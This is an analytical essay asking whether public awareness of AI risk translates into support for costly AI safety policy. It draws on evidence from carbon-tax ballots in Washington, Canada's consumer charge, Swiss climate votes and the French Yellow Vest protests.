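# Does Informing the Public About AI Risk Produce Support for Costly Safety Policy?

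## What counts as informing the public and as supporting a costly policy

People who want governments to restrict a dangerous technology usually start by telling the public about the danger, expecting that once enough people understand the risk, enough will accept the cost of reducing it. Climate policy has been a long test of that expectation. In *Public opinion about climate policies*, a review of survey research, Fairbrother (2022) writes that most people around the world know about climate change, think humans cause it and are concerned about its consequences. The same research finds substantial opposition to carbon taxes, which policy experts widely favour.

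*Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short*, an essay by the energy researcher Jesse Jenkins for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, describes American support for climate policy as "broad but shallow". Large majorities of registered voters worry about climate change and back various measures against it, but support falls steadily as the cost to households rises. Governments have acted accordingly, and as of 2018, 87% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had no carbon price and less than 1% had one that matched even a low estimate of the damage they cause.

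Advocates of strict AI rules may face the same gap. Several of their proposals are *costly policies*, meaning measures that impose a noticeable loss, such as higher prices, fewer jobs, or slower or withdrawn services. Whether informing the public can win support for such measures depends on what people learn and on what counts as support.

### The information deficit model

Researchers in science communication call the view under test the *information deficit model*. It holds that people reject scientific claims, or the policies that seem to follow from them, because they lack information, so giving them the information should change their minds. *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) traces the model through two generations of surveys on the public understanding of science (PUS). From the 1960s, researchers measured how many textbook facts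 people knew. Jon D. Miller's influential 1983 definition of scientific literacy included an appreciation of science's good results, so nobody hostile to science could count as literate. After a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, the concern shifted from ignorance to negative attitudes, and researchers set out to test the axiom "the more you know, the more you love it".

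The sociologist Brian Wynne named the model in order to attack it, in a draft paper for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. Wynne saw it as a symptom of anxious institutions that distrusted the public and earned distrust in return. It is less certain that the Royal Society ever held the view. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, found that the 1985 report argued that a better understanding of science would improve public decisions in general, but explicitly denied that people would then make the "right" ones. A correspondent later pointed Nerlich to a passage that leans towards the opposite view. Nerlich also argues that somebody has to do the job of simply supplying facts.

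Surveys give the axiom little support. Bauer and colleagues report a small positive correlation between knowing science and liking it, which shrinks, sometimes to zero, on controversial subjects. Attitudes also vary more among knowledgeable people. Knowledge does seem to harden attitudes, for or against. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a review by an expert committee of the National Academies in the United States, says the deficit model "is wrong". Audiences may already understand what scientists know and still disagree, or act otherwise, because they also weigh their own goals, needs and values. The National Academies add that, from such a person's point of view, communication may not have failed. The model persists, and Simis and colleagues (2016) found it most among scientists with a low opinion of the social sciences.

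This criticism is strong, but some of it doesn't apply to the question here. A correlation between quiz scores and warmth towards science is little evidence of how somebody would respond to learning a relevant fact about a tax. And the National Academies say that knowledge alone is often insufficient, which is consistent with some knowledge mattering a good deal.

In AI policy, the clearest version of the deficit view comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that "Awareness is the bottleneck". Alfour argues in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of the risk. As evidence, ControlAI cites more than 300 meetings with lawmakers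 and the support of over 110 British lawmakers for its campaign statement, about half of those it briefed. That is a striking rate for a team of fewer than 15. But the statement mentions no cost; it asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and promises that specialised AI will keep boosting growth and public services. There is also no comparison group of similar lawmakers who had no briefing.

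PauseAI, a protest movement that wants a global halt to frontier AI development, holds that most people already want AI slowed down. Its *Theory of Change* instead identifies the race as the first obstacle, because companies and countries gain from being ahead, and politicians who understood the risk might still refuse to slow down. The group still plans to inform the public. A reader who replied to *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum copy of ControlAI's plan, argued that powerful people who heard AI was dangerous responded by founding AI companies. This critic concluded that the problem is a conflict of interest between elites and everybody else, which briefings will not resolve. ControlAI's side answered that entrepreneurs and researchers had merely kept doing their usual jobs, and that democratic institutions spread decisions over many more people.

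### Information about the danger and information about the policy

"Informing the public" can mean providing two kinds of information, which the deficit model does not distinguish between. *Information about the danger* means facts or arguments showing that a problem is real, likely or severe. *Information about the policy* means facts showing how a proposed measure works, whether it would reduce the problem, and who pays and who gains. For example, a chart of rising temperatures is information about the danger, while a worked example of how a carbon tax would change a nurse's heating bill, and what payment the nurse would get back, is information about the policy.

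For AI, the first kind includes the statement by leading scientists and company heads that AI could cause human extinction. The second would explain which companies a licensing law covers, how inspectors could detect a secret training run, and how the law would affect subscription prices. Some messages mix the two. Miotti and colleagues, for example, describe a danger and endorse a remedy when they tell lawmakers that experts can agree on only one sure way to avoid extinction, which is not to build superintelligence. Their briefings also cover how countries could enforce a treaty. So even the organisation closest to the deficit view offers more than warnings, although it expects the warnings to produce most of the support.

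### From hearing to law

"Support" is just as loose a word. Between a fact and a law that lasts there are at least eight steps:

1. hearing of the danger
2. believing in it
3. worrying about it
4. favouring action in general
5. favouring a named measure at a named cost
6. ranking the issue above others
7. voting for the measure
8. still backing it after feeling the cost

People need not go through these steps in order, and legislatures sometimes act without them. The list is useful mainly because people often cite evidence about one step as evidence about a later one.

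*Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 nations, and found that values, ideologies and worldviews predicted belief in climate change far better than education or how much people thought they knew. One reason may be *motivated reasoning*, in which people accept or reject evidence according to whether it suits a view they already hold. But motivated reasoning has limits. In *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments on policy messages, Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020) note that people who meet unwelcome evidence most often move towards it, and that "backfire", in which evidence strengthens the opposite belief, is rare.

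People can believe that AI is dangerous without worrying about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) gives three psychological reasons why talk of extinction by AI fails to mobilise people: they avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle with information unconnected to their own lives.

Steps four and five are the easiest to confuse, but a respondent who wants AI regulated has not yet agreed to pay for any regulation. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) finds general support for careful management and regulation of AI, mostly in North American and European surveys, and low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would have to do it. It also warns that what people think about AI, what they feel about it and what they do are different things.

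The sixth step concerns *salience*, how high an issue ranks among the things people care about when they vote or act. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support. PauseAI concludes that policymakers have no constituency that cares about the risk. ControlAI estimates, mostly from gut feeling by its own account, that it would have a roughly 10% chance of success on $50 million a year. For that estimate it assumes, among other things, that AI risk becomes one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries.

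The *campaign effect* is the change in support for a ballot measure after a real campaign for and against it. This effect can be large enough to defeat proposals that began with a lead. Washington State's voters, for instance, rejected carbon charges in 2016 and again in 2018.

### Carbon taxes, and why they are a useful comparison

A carbon tax charges a set amount for each ton of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases. Companies usually pay the tax, but they pass much of it on through higher prices for petrol, heating, electricity and goods. Economists call the way the cost is finally divided among people the tax's *incidence*. Richer households emit more in total, but poorer ones spend a larger share of their income on carbon-heavy goods, so the tax on its own tends to take a larger share of annual income from the poor. As a share of household consumption, Jenkins notes, the burden in the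 United States is roughly equal across income groups. A *carbon tax with dividend* returns the revenue to residents, usually in equal amounts per person, so a household that emits less than average gets back more than it pays.

By Jenkins's figures, even a carbon price of $10 a ton, far below most estimates of the damage, would add about nine cents to a gallon of gasoline and $250 to $500 a year to an average American household's spending, assuming no one changes their habits and no money is returned. In several surveys, a majority would accept an increase of no more than about $80 to $180. Jenkins doubts that dividends would close the gap, because they only return what the tax took, and people may prefer not to pay it in the first place.

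Strict AI rules would distribute benefits and costs much as carbon pricing does. Everyone would benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe, including people in other countries and people not yet born, but nobody could identify a disaster that the rules had prevented. The costs would come early and fall hardest on a few rich, well-organised companies, which would have strong reasons to oppose the rules. A country acting alone would bear the costs of its own rules, and the danger might still grow elsewhere. Carbon pricing also has a long record of votes, protests and experiments, which AI policy mostly lacks.

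A carbon tax raises the price drivers see at the pump, whereas an AI safety rule may deprive people of a product they never knew they would have had. Jenkins observes that politicians prefer such indirect costs, which may give AI rules an advantage. Miotti and colleagues might add another difference, since they blame the environmental movement's failures partly on its lack of focus, which they say led it to oppose useful measures such as nuclear power. That may be true, but it hardly explains why a household that accepts climate science balks at paying $250.

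The costs of AI rules would depend on the rule. Some plausible ones:

| Rule | Who pays first | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and outside audits before release | Developers | Subscribers, through higher prices and later releases; small firms that cannot spread a fixed cost |
| Liability for harm | Developers and their insurers | Users in fields such as medicine or law, if developers withdraw risky services |
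| Limits on computing power | Chip makers and data centre owners | Construction workers, towns that expected tax income, pension savers who hold the shares |
| Withdrawal of a model that fails a safety test | Its developer | People and businesses that built their work around it |
| A pause or ban on more capable systems | Leading AI companies | Patients and consumers who would have gained from later systems; countries that give up a military edge |

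ControlAI's leaders are candid about the last row, writing that a ban would significantly slow improvements in general-purpose AI, forgo economic and military advantages, and require expensive rewards and penalties for countries that held out. But some people might see a slowdown as a gain, such as an illustrator whose clients are switching to image generators.

### An illustration with invented numbers

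Suppose a person supports a policy if

p × e × B + F > c

where p is the chance of harm that the person believes in, e the share of that harm the policy would remove (again in the person's own estimate), B the value to that person of avoiding the harm, c the personal cost, and F everything else, such as fairness, trust in the government or party loyalty, put into dollars. F can be negative. Nobody does this sum at a polling station. It is a sketch of how the considerations combine, and every number in it is invented.

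Suppose B is $20,000, c is $250 and F is zero. Someone who sees a 5% chance of harm (p) and thinks the policy would remove 2% of it (e) values the policy at 0.05 × 0.02 × 20,000 = $20. A documentary that doubles p to 10% raises this to $40, which is still less than $250. If instead p stays at 5% and an explanation of the policy raises e to 30%, the value becomes $300 and the person supports the policy.

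The comparison is a little unfair, since p only doubled while e rose fifteenfold. Doubling e would also have yielded just $40, because the two count equally in a product. The sketch does show that the effect of changing one term depends on the size of the other. At e = 2%, the person would need to believe in a 62.5% chance of harm before accepting the cost. At e = 30%, the same documentary adds $300 instead of $20. For somebody who puts the danger at 1%, even a perfect policy is worth only $200. Information about the danger can therefore raise support among people who already think the remedy works. Experiments would have to show whether p or e is easier to move in practice.

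One could object that $20,000 is far too low a value for B when the harm is human extinction. If B is $10 million, the original sceptic, with p at 5% and e at 2%, values the policy at $10,000, and an e of just 0.05% would be enough to cover the $250 cost. ControlAI reasons similarly that almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence, so there is little to disagree about once people know about the risk.

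But people must still believe the policy would work at least a little. If e is zero, because "China will build it anyway", no B is large enough. If e is negative, because a person thinks a ban at home would hand the lead to somebody more reckless, a larger B strengthens their opposition. ControlAI's forum critic feared that politicians would reason this way, hearing of the danger and resolving to get there first. People also may not multiply tiny chances by enormous stakes; if Trippenbach and colleagues are right about reminders of death, many will avoid the subject. The objection does succeed against the claim that voters would need detailed knowledge of a treaty, since modest confidence in it might be enough.

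F, the leftover term in the sketch, deserves more attention than such terms usually get. In *Carbon tax acceptability with information provision and mixed revenue uses* (2021), the perceived fairness of a carbon tax predicted acceptance better than its perceived effectiveness did. That is a correlation, and people who already dislike a tax may call it unfair as a result. *Limiting support for environmental policies* (2024) addressed this problem by varying fairness experimentally, in studies of taxes on meat, plastics and carbon with participants from the United States, Britain and India. Unfairness was a stronger barrier to support than cost or ineffectiveness. It also made people think a carbon tax would cut emissions less. The terms of the sketch are therefore not independent, because a policy that seems unfair scores lower on both F and e.

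### How an information experiment works

An *information experiment* is a survey that tests whether facts change minds by giving them to a randomly chosen part of the respondents. The rest form the *control group*, which receives no information or neutral information. Random assignment is needed because people who already know a fact differ in many other ways from people who don't. If the randomly assigned groups are large enough, a difference in their later answers comes from the facts. Researchers can also give one group information about the danger and another information about the policy, and compare the effects directly, as a 20-country survey on climate change did with short films.

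*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) explains how to run such experiments well. Researchers often ask for people's beliefs beforehand, because the same figure will push optimists and pessimists in opposite directions and the average may hide both shifts. Respondents may also guess what the researchers hope to hear. One remedy is to question them again some weeks later in a survey that looks unrelated, which also shows whether the effect lasts. Effects often fade. In one experiment, people who saw a professional forecast of the risk of recession closed about 32% of the gap between their own estimate and the forecast, but two weeks later the figure was 13%.

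Haaland and colleagues report that attitudes and behaviour typically change much less than beliefs, and that large changes in belief often leave policy preferences unchanged. In one exception, Americans who read research showing that low-skilled immigration had not harmed the labour market became more optimistic about its effects by 17% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) and more favourable to such immigration by 14%. The research concerned what a policy does and who loses by it. One experiment cannot establish that this is why people's policy views changed, but the result fits the distinction between the two kinds of information.

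Changes in support can be reported in percentage points or as relative changes, and the two are easy to confuse. For a vote, the change in points and the starting level matter. Reynolds and colleagues pooled 35 experimental comparisons and found that evidence of a policy's effectiveness raised support by an amount equivalent to a move from 50% to 54%. That is a rise of four percentage points, or a relative rise of 8%. If support had started at 10%, the same four points would have been a relative rise of 40%, but support would have reached only 14%, far short of a majority.

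The same review pooled ten comparisons in which people read that a policy did not work or did harm. Support fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 44%. Given the margins of error, this effect is too close in size to the effect of positive evidence to show that negative evidence changes support more. Reynolds and colleagues rated most of the studies at high risk of bias. In nearly all these experiments, respondents received one message and the control group received none, whereas voters in a referendum hear both positive and negative messages.

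## How voters have decided on carbon prices

Washington State voters rejected a carbon tax in November 2016, in the first such vote in the United States, and rejected another in November 2018. Washington is one of the country's more liberal states, and national polls at the time found broad support for taxing carbon.

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019) compare the two results with those polls in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* In 2016, 50% of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels to reduce emissions. When asked whether fossil fuel companies should have to pay a carbon tax, 68% said yes in 2018 and 72% in 2019. The later question describes a tax paid by companies and doesn't mention the price of petrol, so some respondents may have supported a tax they thought someone else would pay.

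### Two ways to spend the money

Initiative 732 (I-732), the 2016 proposal, came from Carbon Washington, a small grassroots group led by the economist Yoram Bauman. The group wanted to attract moderates and conservatives, so it made the tax revenue-neutral, meaning the state would cut other taxes by roughly the amount it collected. Initiative 1631 (I-1631), the 2018 proposal, came from the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labour and social justice groups that wanted to spend the revenue on green projects.

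| | I-732 (2016) | I-1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after six months, rising 3.5% a year to $100 | $15 from 2020, rising $2 a year until the state meets its emission goals |
| Use of the revenue | Lower sales tax, rebate for low-income workers, lower tax on manufacturers | 70% air quality and energy, 25% water and forests, 5% communities |
| Campaign spending for | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
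| Campaign spending against | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Yes vote | 40.75% | 43.44% |

Most of the Alliance's members had opposed I-732 or declined to support it. They feared it would drain the state budget. The state's financial office expected revenue to fall by 0.95%, while Carbon Washington expected a small rise. The members also wanted money for green jobs and poor communities, and thought such spending polled better. They felt Bauman's group had shut them out of the drafting. On his website, Stand-Up Economist, Bauman calls 41% of the vote "not bad" for a campaign opposed by nearly everybody.

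In a poll of Washington voters just after the 2016 election, 67% wanted action on climate change, and almost 30% thought I-732 was "too flawed" and wanted to wait for something better (Naked Capitalism, 2018). In 2018 the critics wrote their own measure, and its share of the vote was less than three percentage points higher than I-732's. Some of the voters who had wanted to wait may have found new flaws in it, but it seems likely that many of them disliked any carbon tax.

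I-1631 did gain where its drafters had hoped. It ran 12.5 points ahead of I-732 in the least Republican tenth of precincts, but slightly behind it in conservative precincts. Anderson and colleagues calculate that a 12.5-point gain in every left-leaning precinct would still have left I-1631 at 47.6%. The measure also drew a richer opponent, the Western States Petroleum Association, which had been neutral in 2016 and spent about $30 million to defeat it. Oil companies had a lot to lose. *Carbon taxes and stranded assets* (Carattini and Sen, 2019) found that the rejection of even these modest, single-state taxes moved share prices substantially, especially those of carbon-intensive firms.

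### Ideology and cost

Anderson and colleagues analysed 6,038 precincts, the small districts in which the state counts votes. They measured how conservative each precinct was by its votes on twelve other ballot measures, on issues such as gun control and the minimum wage. This index alone explains 91% of the variation between precincts in support for the carbon taxes, compared with 87% for the Republican share of the presidential vote. Support falls by 81 points from the most liberal precinct to the most conservative. Two of the twelve measures were about an oil pipeline tax and a clean car subsidy, so the index partly reflects attitudes to environmental policy itself, but votes on gun control and the minimum wage also predicted the carbon vote.

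These percentages measure differences in how places voted, so they don't show that the cost hardly mattered. A cost that is the same everywhere cannot explain such differences, however much people mind paying it, and in Washington the cost was nearly the same everywhere. Using data on commuting, home size and energy use, Anderson and colleagues estimated that it averaged $266 per person per year, with a standard deviation between precincts of only $35.

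To test whether cost affected the vote, they compared precincts that were alike in ideology, income and other respects but differed in how many people drove to work and how large their homes were. Precincts facing higher costs had a lower share of yes votes. To convert votes into dollars, they modeled the logarithm of the odds of a yes vote, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share voting yes. It falls by 1.15 for every extra $1,000 of annual cost.

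For example, a precinct that votes 40% yes has log-odds of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. Dividing by 1.15 gives about −0.353 thousand dollars, so its voters behave as if the whole proposal would leave them $353 a year worse off. The tax accounts for $266 of that loss. The remaining −$87 is the value they put on everything else in the proposal, including lower emissions and the tax cuts. Averaged across the state, this remainder was between −$64 and −$80 for I-732 and between $3 and $16 for I-1631.

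On these figures, the average voter gave almost no weight to either the tax cuts or the green spending. Anderson and colleagues suspect that people did not trust the state to return the money it collected. Some households were right to be sceptical. I-732's rebate would have helped many poorer families substantially, but a considerable number of households would still have paid hundreds of dollars more each year, and some of the benefit of the lower sales tax would have gone to the well-off.

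The dollar values are fragile, however, because they assume that driving and house size affect votes only through the cost, once the model has allowed for everything else. If voters in the 40% precinct minded each dollar twice as much as the model estimates, they would value the whole proposal at −$176 and everything except the tax at +$90. The $266 cost also assumes an average price of about $50 a ton over the life of the policy. At the opening price of $15, the cost would have been nearer $80 a year. The votes don't show whether people were thinking about the first bill or the whole schedule.

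In *The Economics and Politics of Carbon Taxes and Regulations*, Reed, O'Reilly and Hall (2019) studied the vote on I-732 by zip code and found that voters facing greater risk from climate change did not appear to think the measure worth its expected cost. This is some evidence against the view that awareness of a danger produces support for a remedy, although people can live in a threatened place without knowing it.

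### The campaign effect

On 5 and 6 November 2018, before the results came out, Anderson and colleagues asked about 3,800 Americans how they would vote on I-1631 or, if they lived outside Washington, on the same measure in their own state. Of the national sample, weighted to resemble the electorate, 67% said yes. Washington residents were about 20 percentage points less likely to say yes than people elsewhere with the same ideology and demographics.

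To check whether Washingtonians support environmental policy less than their general politics would suggest, the survey included eleven other questions on energy and the environment, such as whether to rejoin the Kyoto climate treaty or drill for oil in an Arctic wildlife refuge. Depending on the question, Washington was between 5 points less green and 8 points more green than the rest of the country.

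Anderson and colleagues then combined the two comparisons, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 48% of Washingtonians support the carbon tax and 70% support Kyoto, a gap of 22 points. In other states the figures are 67% and 69%, a gap of two points. The difference between the gaps is 20 points, which is how much worse the carbon tax does in Washington than the state's general support for environmental policy can explain. With the real data, the difference was between 15 and 25 points, depending on which of the eleven policies served as the comparison. Repeating the calculation for the other 49 states produced no difference as large. Only Washingtonians had experienced campaigns for and against a carbon tax, so Anderson and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of the campaigns.

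There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure:

- The survey took place once, after both campaigns. Washingtonians may have disliked carbon taxes in particular all along, and nobody had asked them beforehand.
- About 2% of Americans live in Washington, so a sample of this size would contain fewer than a hundred of them. The margin of error runs from roughly 10 to 30 points.
- Respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Even after reweighting, the Washington sample overstated the actual vote there.
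- Washingtonians were reporting a real decision, whereas everybody else was imagining one. Part of the gap may come from that difference alone, without anybody having heard a campaign argument.

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor dropped the 20-point figure from the abstract of a June 2022 revision, which concludes more cautiously that polls showing majority support "can be misleading". The abstract of the journal version (2023) also omits the figure. But their forecast for other states had become more pessimistic. In 2019 they expected that I-1631 would have passed narrowly in Vermont, with 50.2%, if the state had allowed such a vote. By 2022 they thought no other state was liberal enough to pass it.

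It would be a mistake to discard the idea along with the number.

 

Other evidence suggests that support falls during a campaign. A month before the 2018 election, the Elway Poll of 400 registered Washington voters had I-1631 ahead by 50% to 36%, with 14% undecided. The initiative received 43% of the vote, a drop slightly larger than sampling error alone would usually produce. California initiatives that start with 51% support typically end at about 40% when opponents spend twice as much as supporters. Opposition spending can't be the whole explanation, since I-732's supporters outspent its opponents by two to one and still lost badly.

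Nevada and Arizona make a rough natural comparison. In November 2018 both voted on whether to require utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Nevada's main utility stayed neutral, and 59% voted yes. In Arizona the parent company of the largest utility spent nearly $38 million against the measure, and state officials added to the ballot description that the rule would apply "irrespective of cost to consumers". Only 31% voted yes. The two electorates differ, but their underlying views on renewable energy are unlikely to be 28 points apart.

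Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways a campaign might lower support, but they cannot separate the effects. Voters facing a real decision may prefer the status quo. They also hear the opponents' arguments. I-1631's drafters had carefully called their charge a "fee", but the opposition's website called it a "$2.3 Billion Energy Tax". Such labels can affect votes. Since 2019, Texas has required ballot text for school bonds to include the words "this is a property tax increase". *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment* (2026) compares these bonds with other municipal bonds, which carry no such warning, and finds that the share of school bonds that passed fell by about nine percentage points.

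Survey researchers can produce a similar drop in support without any campaign by stating the policy's cost. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) describe experiments by Bechtel and Scheve in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which raising the stated household cost of a global climate agreement from 1% to 2% of GDP cut support by 20 points. The Texas ballots, the Arizona ballots and these surveys all added information about the policy, and that information lowered support. Explaining a costly measure increases support only if what people learn is better than what they had assumed.

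### What the voters knew

A vote has real consequences, unlike a survey answer. But a ballot records only yes or no, not whether the voter knew about the rebate, misjudged the cost, or followed a party. Two experiments around the Washington votes help explain why people voted as they did.

Prominent Democrats and Republicans had endorsed I-732, and others in each party had opposed it. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, could therefore show prospective voters real endorsements that made the tax look like either a Democratic or a Republican policy. They randomly assigned 504 people to see one version or the other, and later ran a similar study with 1,178. Democrats supported the tax more than Republicans in both conditions, but the difference was larger when Democrats appeared to be for it and Republicans against. Belief in climate change did not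 weaken this effect, and people who knew more about the policy were more polarised.

That last finding is only a correlation. People who know the details of a ballot initiative tend to follow politics and know what their side thinks, so teaching the details to everyone else might not polarise them. The experiment is also in some tension with the precinct data, in which an endorsement of I-732 by the local state legislator made no difference to the vote. Few voters may have heard about those endorsements, whereas the experiment showed them to participants.

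The second experiment directly tested how information affects actual votes. In the days before the I-1631 vote, Carattini, Chatterjee and Cherry (2025), in *Voting and information*, gave more than 285,000 people facts about carbon taxes. Their preregistered plan, *Climate Levy, Informational Messages, Acceptability, and Treatment Effects* (2018), was to show online advertisements in randomly chosen precincts and compare official results there with those elsewhere. One message explained that carbon taxes reduce emissions, an effect people tend to underestimate. Another explained that I-1631 reserved its revenue for particular purposes.

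The advertisements raised the yes vote on I-1631, mainly through the message about the revenue, but the initiative still lost by 13 points. The effect was larger in precincts that leaned against the initiative, where the media had said little about carbon taxes, or where coverage had questioned whether such taxes work. These differences fit the idea that information about a policy works best on people who lack it or have heard only the case against the policy. The results are better evidence than a survey can give, because people voted by secret ballot and had no researcher to please. However, both messages concerned the policy, so the experiment cannot show that warnings about climate change would have done worse.

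### Washington keeps a carbon price

Washington's legislature adopted a carbon price anyway in 2021, when it passed a *cap-and-invest* law. Under the law, the state limits total emissions, sells companies permits to emit, and spends the proceeds on environmental purposes. Senator Reuven Carlyle, who chaired the environment committee, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that an earlier law requiring clean electricity had persuaded politicians that something bigger was possible. The carbon price took effect in January 2023.

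In November 2024 the state's voters considered Initiative 2117 (I-2117), which would have repealed the law and barred the state from adopting a similar one. Its backers campaigned on the price of petrol. About 62% voted to keep the law, whereas 41% and then 43% had voted for a carbon price in the earlier ballots.

Carattini, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Experiencing Carbon Pricing*, attribute the change to voters' experience of living with carbon pricing. Comparing votes across small areas, they find that this experience raised support among voters of all political leanings. In their survey, Washingtonians had grown more supportive of the law they were living under, but not of carbon pricing or climate policy in general. So the shift probably did not come from greater alarm about the climate. On the same day, Washington voters narrowly approved a measure protecting access to natural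 gas.

A "no" vote in 2024 also kept the carbon price in place, whereas in 2016 and 2018 it had kept carbon untaxed, so any preference for the existing arrangement now favoured carbon pricing. The defenders had more money this time and could point to results. The programme had raised over $2 billion by October 2024, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New modeling shows the power and potential of cap-and-invest in Washington state* (2024). The state had used some of that money to take $200 off the electricity bills of many low- and middle-income households shortly before the election.

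The carbon price was temporarily low when Washington voted on repeal. The Washington Policy Center, a think tank critical of the law, argues that permit prices had fallen because buyers feared that repeal would make permits worthless, and points to a jump in prices after the vote. Voters had probably paid more earlier, since the same organisation found that the difference in fuel prices between Washington and a neighbouring state had stayed close to what permit prices implied since the beginning of 2023.

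### Canada drops its consumer charge

Canada dropped its consumer carbon price in 2025, even though the public had had years to get used to it. The federal government introduced a charge on fuel in 2019 in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own, and returned about 90% of the revenue to households. The governing Liberals kept the charge through two elections. By April 2024 it had reached 80 Canadian dollars a ton, or about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol, and the Conservative opposition had made "axe the tax" its main slogan. On his first day as prime minister in March 2025, Mark Carney set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April but kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters. British Columbia, which had taxed carbon since 2008, also ended its consumer tax on 1 April.

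No referendum decided this, so it is better evidence of what politicians believed about voters than of what voters wanted. Carney's Liberals won the election that April, but so much of the campaign concerned Donald Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada that the result is weak evidence of how voters viewed carbon prices.

The cost of carbon pricing was easier for drivers to see in Canada than in Washington. Canadian drivers faced a charge that rose by a published amount every April, and the money came back in separate payments that many recipients did not notice or did not connect with the charge. In Washington, the cost was hidden in the wholesale price of fuel, and the revenue went to projects and bill credits that politicians could point to. Canada's surviving industrial price also reaches households only indirectly. On paper, the Canadian consumer charge was better for most family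 budgets than Washington's design, but it was easier to campaign against. Two cases are not enough to show whether visibility made the difference, especially since Canada's charge was rising during a period of high inflation.

### Swiss voters and the visible bill

Switzerland votes on climate measures more often than any other country. In March 2015, 92% of voters rejected a proposal to replace value added tax with a tax on non-renewable energy. That result is weak evidence of how they would vote on a modest carbon tax, because replacing the government's largest source of revenue would have required very high energy prices.

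The June 2021 vote was a fairer test. Parliament had revised the country's carbon law to allow a higher levy on heating fuel, add a charge of 30 to 120 francs to airline tickets, and let fuel importers raise petrol prices by a few centimes a litre. Much of the revenue from the levies would have gone back to residents and businesses. Most major parties supported the law, but opponents called it expensive, useless and unfair, and 51.6% of voters rejected it. People surveyed about carbon taxes raise the same three objections, all of which are compatible with believing that climate change is dangerous.

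Two years later, 59% of voters approved a law committing Switzerland to net zero emissions by 2050. It contained no new taxes and offered subsidies for replacing old heating systems and for new technology in industry. Its goal was more ambitious than that of the 2021 proposal, but its cost was less visible because the subsidies would come from the general budget. It also helped that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made dependence on imported gas and oil look risky, and that two pesticide initiatives that had drawn rural voters to the polls in 2021 were no longer on the ballot.

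As in the Washington advertisements, information about where the money would go changed Swiss views on carbon taxes, at least in a survey. *Green Taxes in a Post-Paris World* (2017), a study by Carattini and co-authors cited by Anderson and colleagues, asked Swiss respondents to choose between hypothetical carbon taxes. They preferred taxes that funded green projects. Once they learned how the costs and benefits would fall on different households, they also approved of returning the money in equal payments.

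More recent votes follow a similar pattern, with one exception. In October 2025, 53% of voters in Hamburg backed moving the city's climate neutrality target from 2045 to 2040. The measure set yearly emission limits but did not specify a price. In February 2025, 70% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have required the economy to stay within the planet's ecological limits within ten years, after opponents warned of much higher prices.

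The exception was a November 2025 vote on a proposal by the youth wing of the Swiss Social Democrats to fund climate policy with a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs. Almost no voter would ever have owed the tax, yet 78% voted no. Opponents had argued that the richest families would leave the country and that everyone else would have to make up the lost tax revenue. Voters who believed this had a reason to reject the tax even if they would never owe it themselves.

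## Fuel tax protests and beliefs about who loses

France introduced a carbon tax on fuel in 2014, at €7 per ton of carbon dioxide. By 2018 the tax had risen to €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Drivers hardly noticed the January 2018 increase because oil was cheap. Then oil prices climbed, a petition against the cost of petrol spread online, and on 17 November 2018 protesters occupied roundabouts and toll stations across the country. They became known as the Yellow Vests because they wore the fluorescent safety vests that French drivers must carry. The government abandoned the planned increases and froze the tax.

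The protests continued after the freeze, and Bruegel's *Fifty shades of yellow* recounts that the protesters' demands shifted to stagnant purchasing power. On 10 December President Emmanuel Macron cancelled a tax rise for pensioners and raised in-work benefits, adding 8.5% to the income of people on the minimum wage. The protesters dismissed these measures and turned to political demands. According to LSE's *The Yellow Vests* (2019), a right for citizens to call referendums was high on their list.

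### What the protesters objected to

Surveys suggest that the Yellow Vests and their supporters cared about the environment about as much as the wider population did, although many commentators took the movement for a revolt against climate policy and several environmental organisations praised the government for holding firm. *Are movements against climate-change policy anti-environmental?* (Levain, Persico and colleagues, 2022) reviews the main surveys. In one of 2,000 people in the southern region of Occitanie, 88% of the movement's supporters thought climate change was real, compared with 90% of the whole sample, and 74% thought fighting it should be a political priority, compared with 73%. Among 5,500 Yellow Vests who answered a questionnaire on Facebook, 8% named the environment as the country's most important issue, the same share as in the general population. Far more named purchasing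 power (25%) or inequality (24%).

Researchers also asked protesters on the street what they thought of the fuel tax. Of the 927 who replied in their own words, fewer than 3% objected to ecology as such or to the principle of the measure. The most common complaint was that the government was using the environment as a pretext. A fifth called the tax unfair because it fell on people who were already struggling while "major polluters" escaped it. Some protesters may have made their motives sound better than they were, since the press was calling them selfish at the time. But the Occitanie survey, which sampled voters at home, supports the same conclusion.

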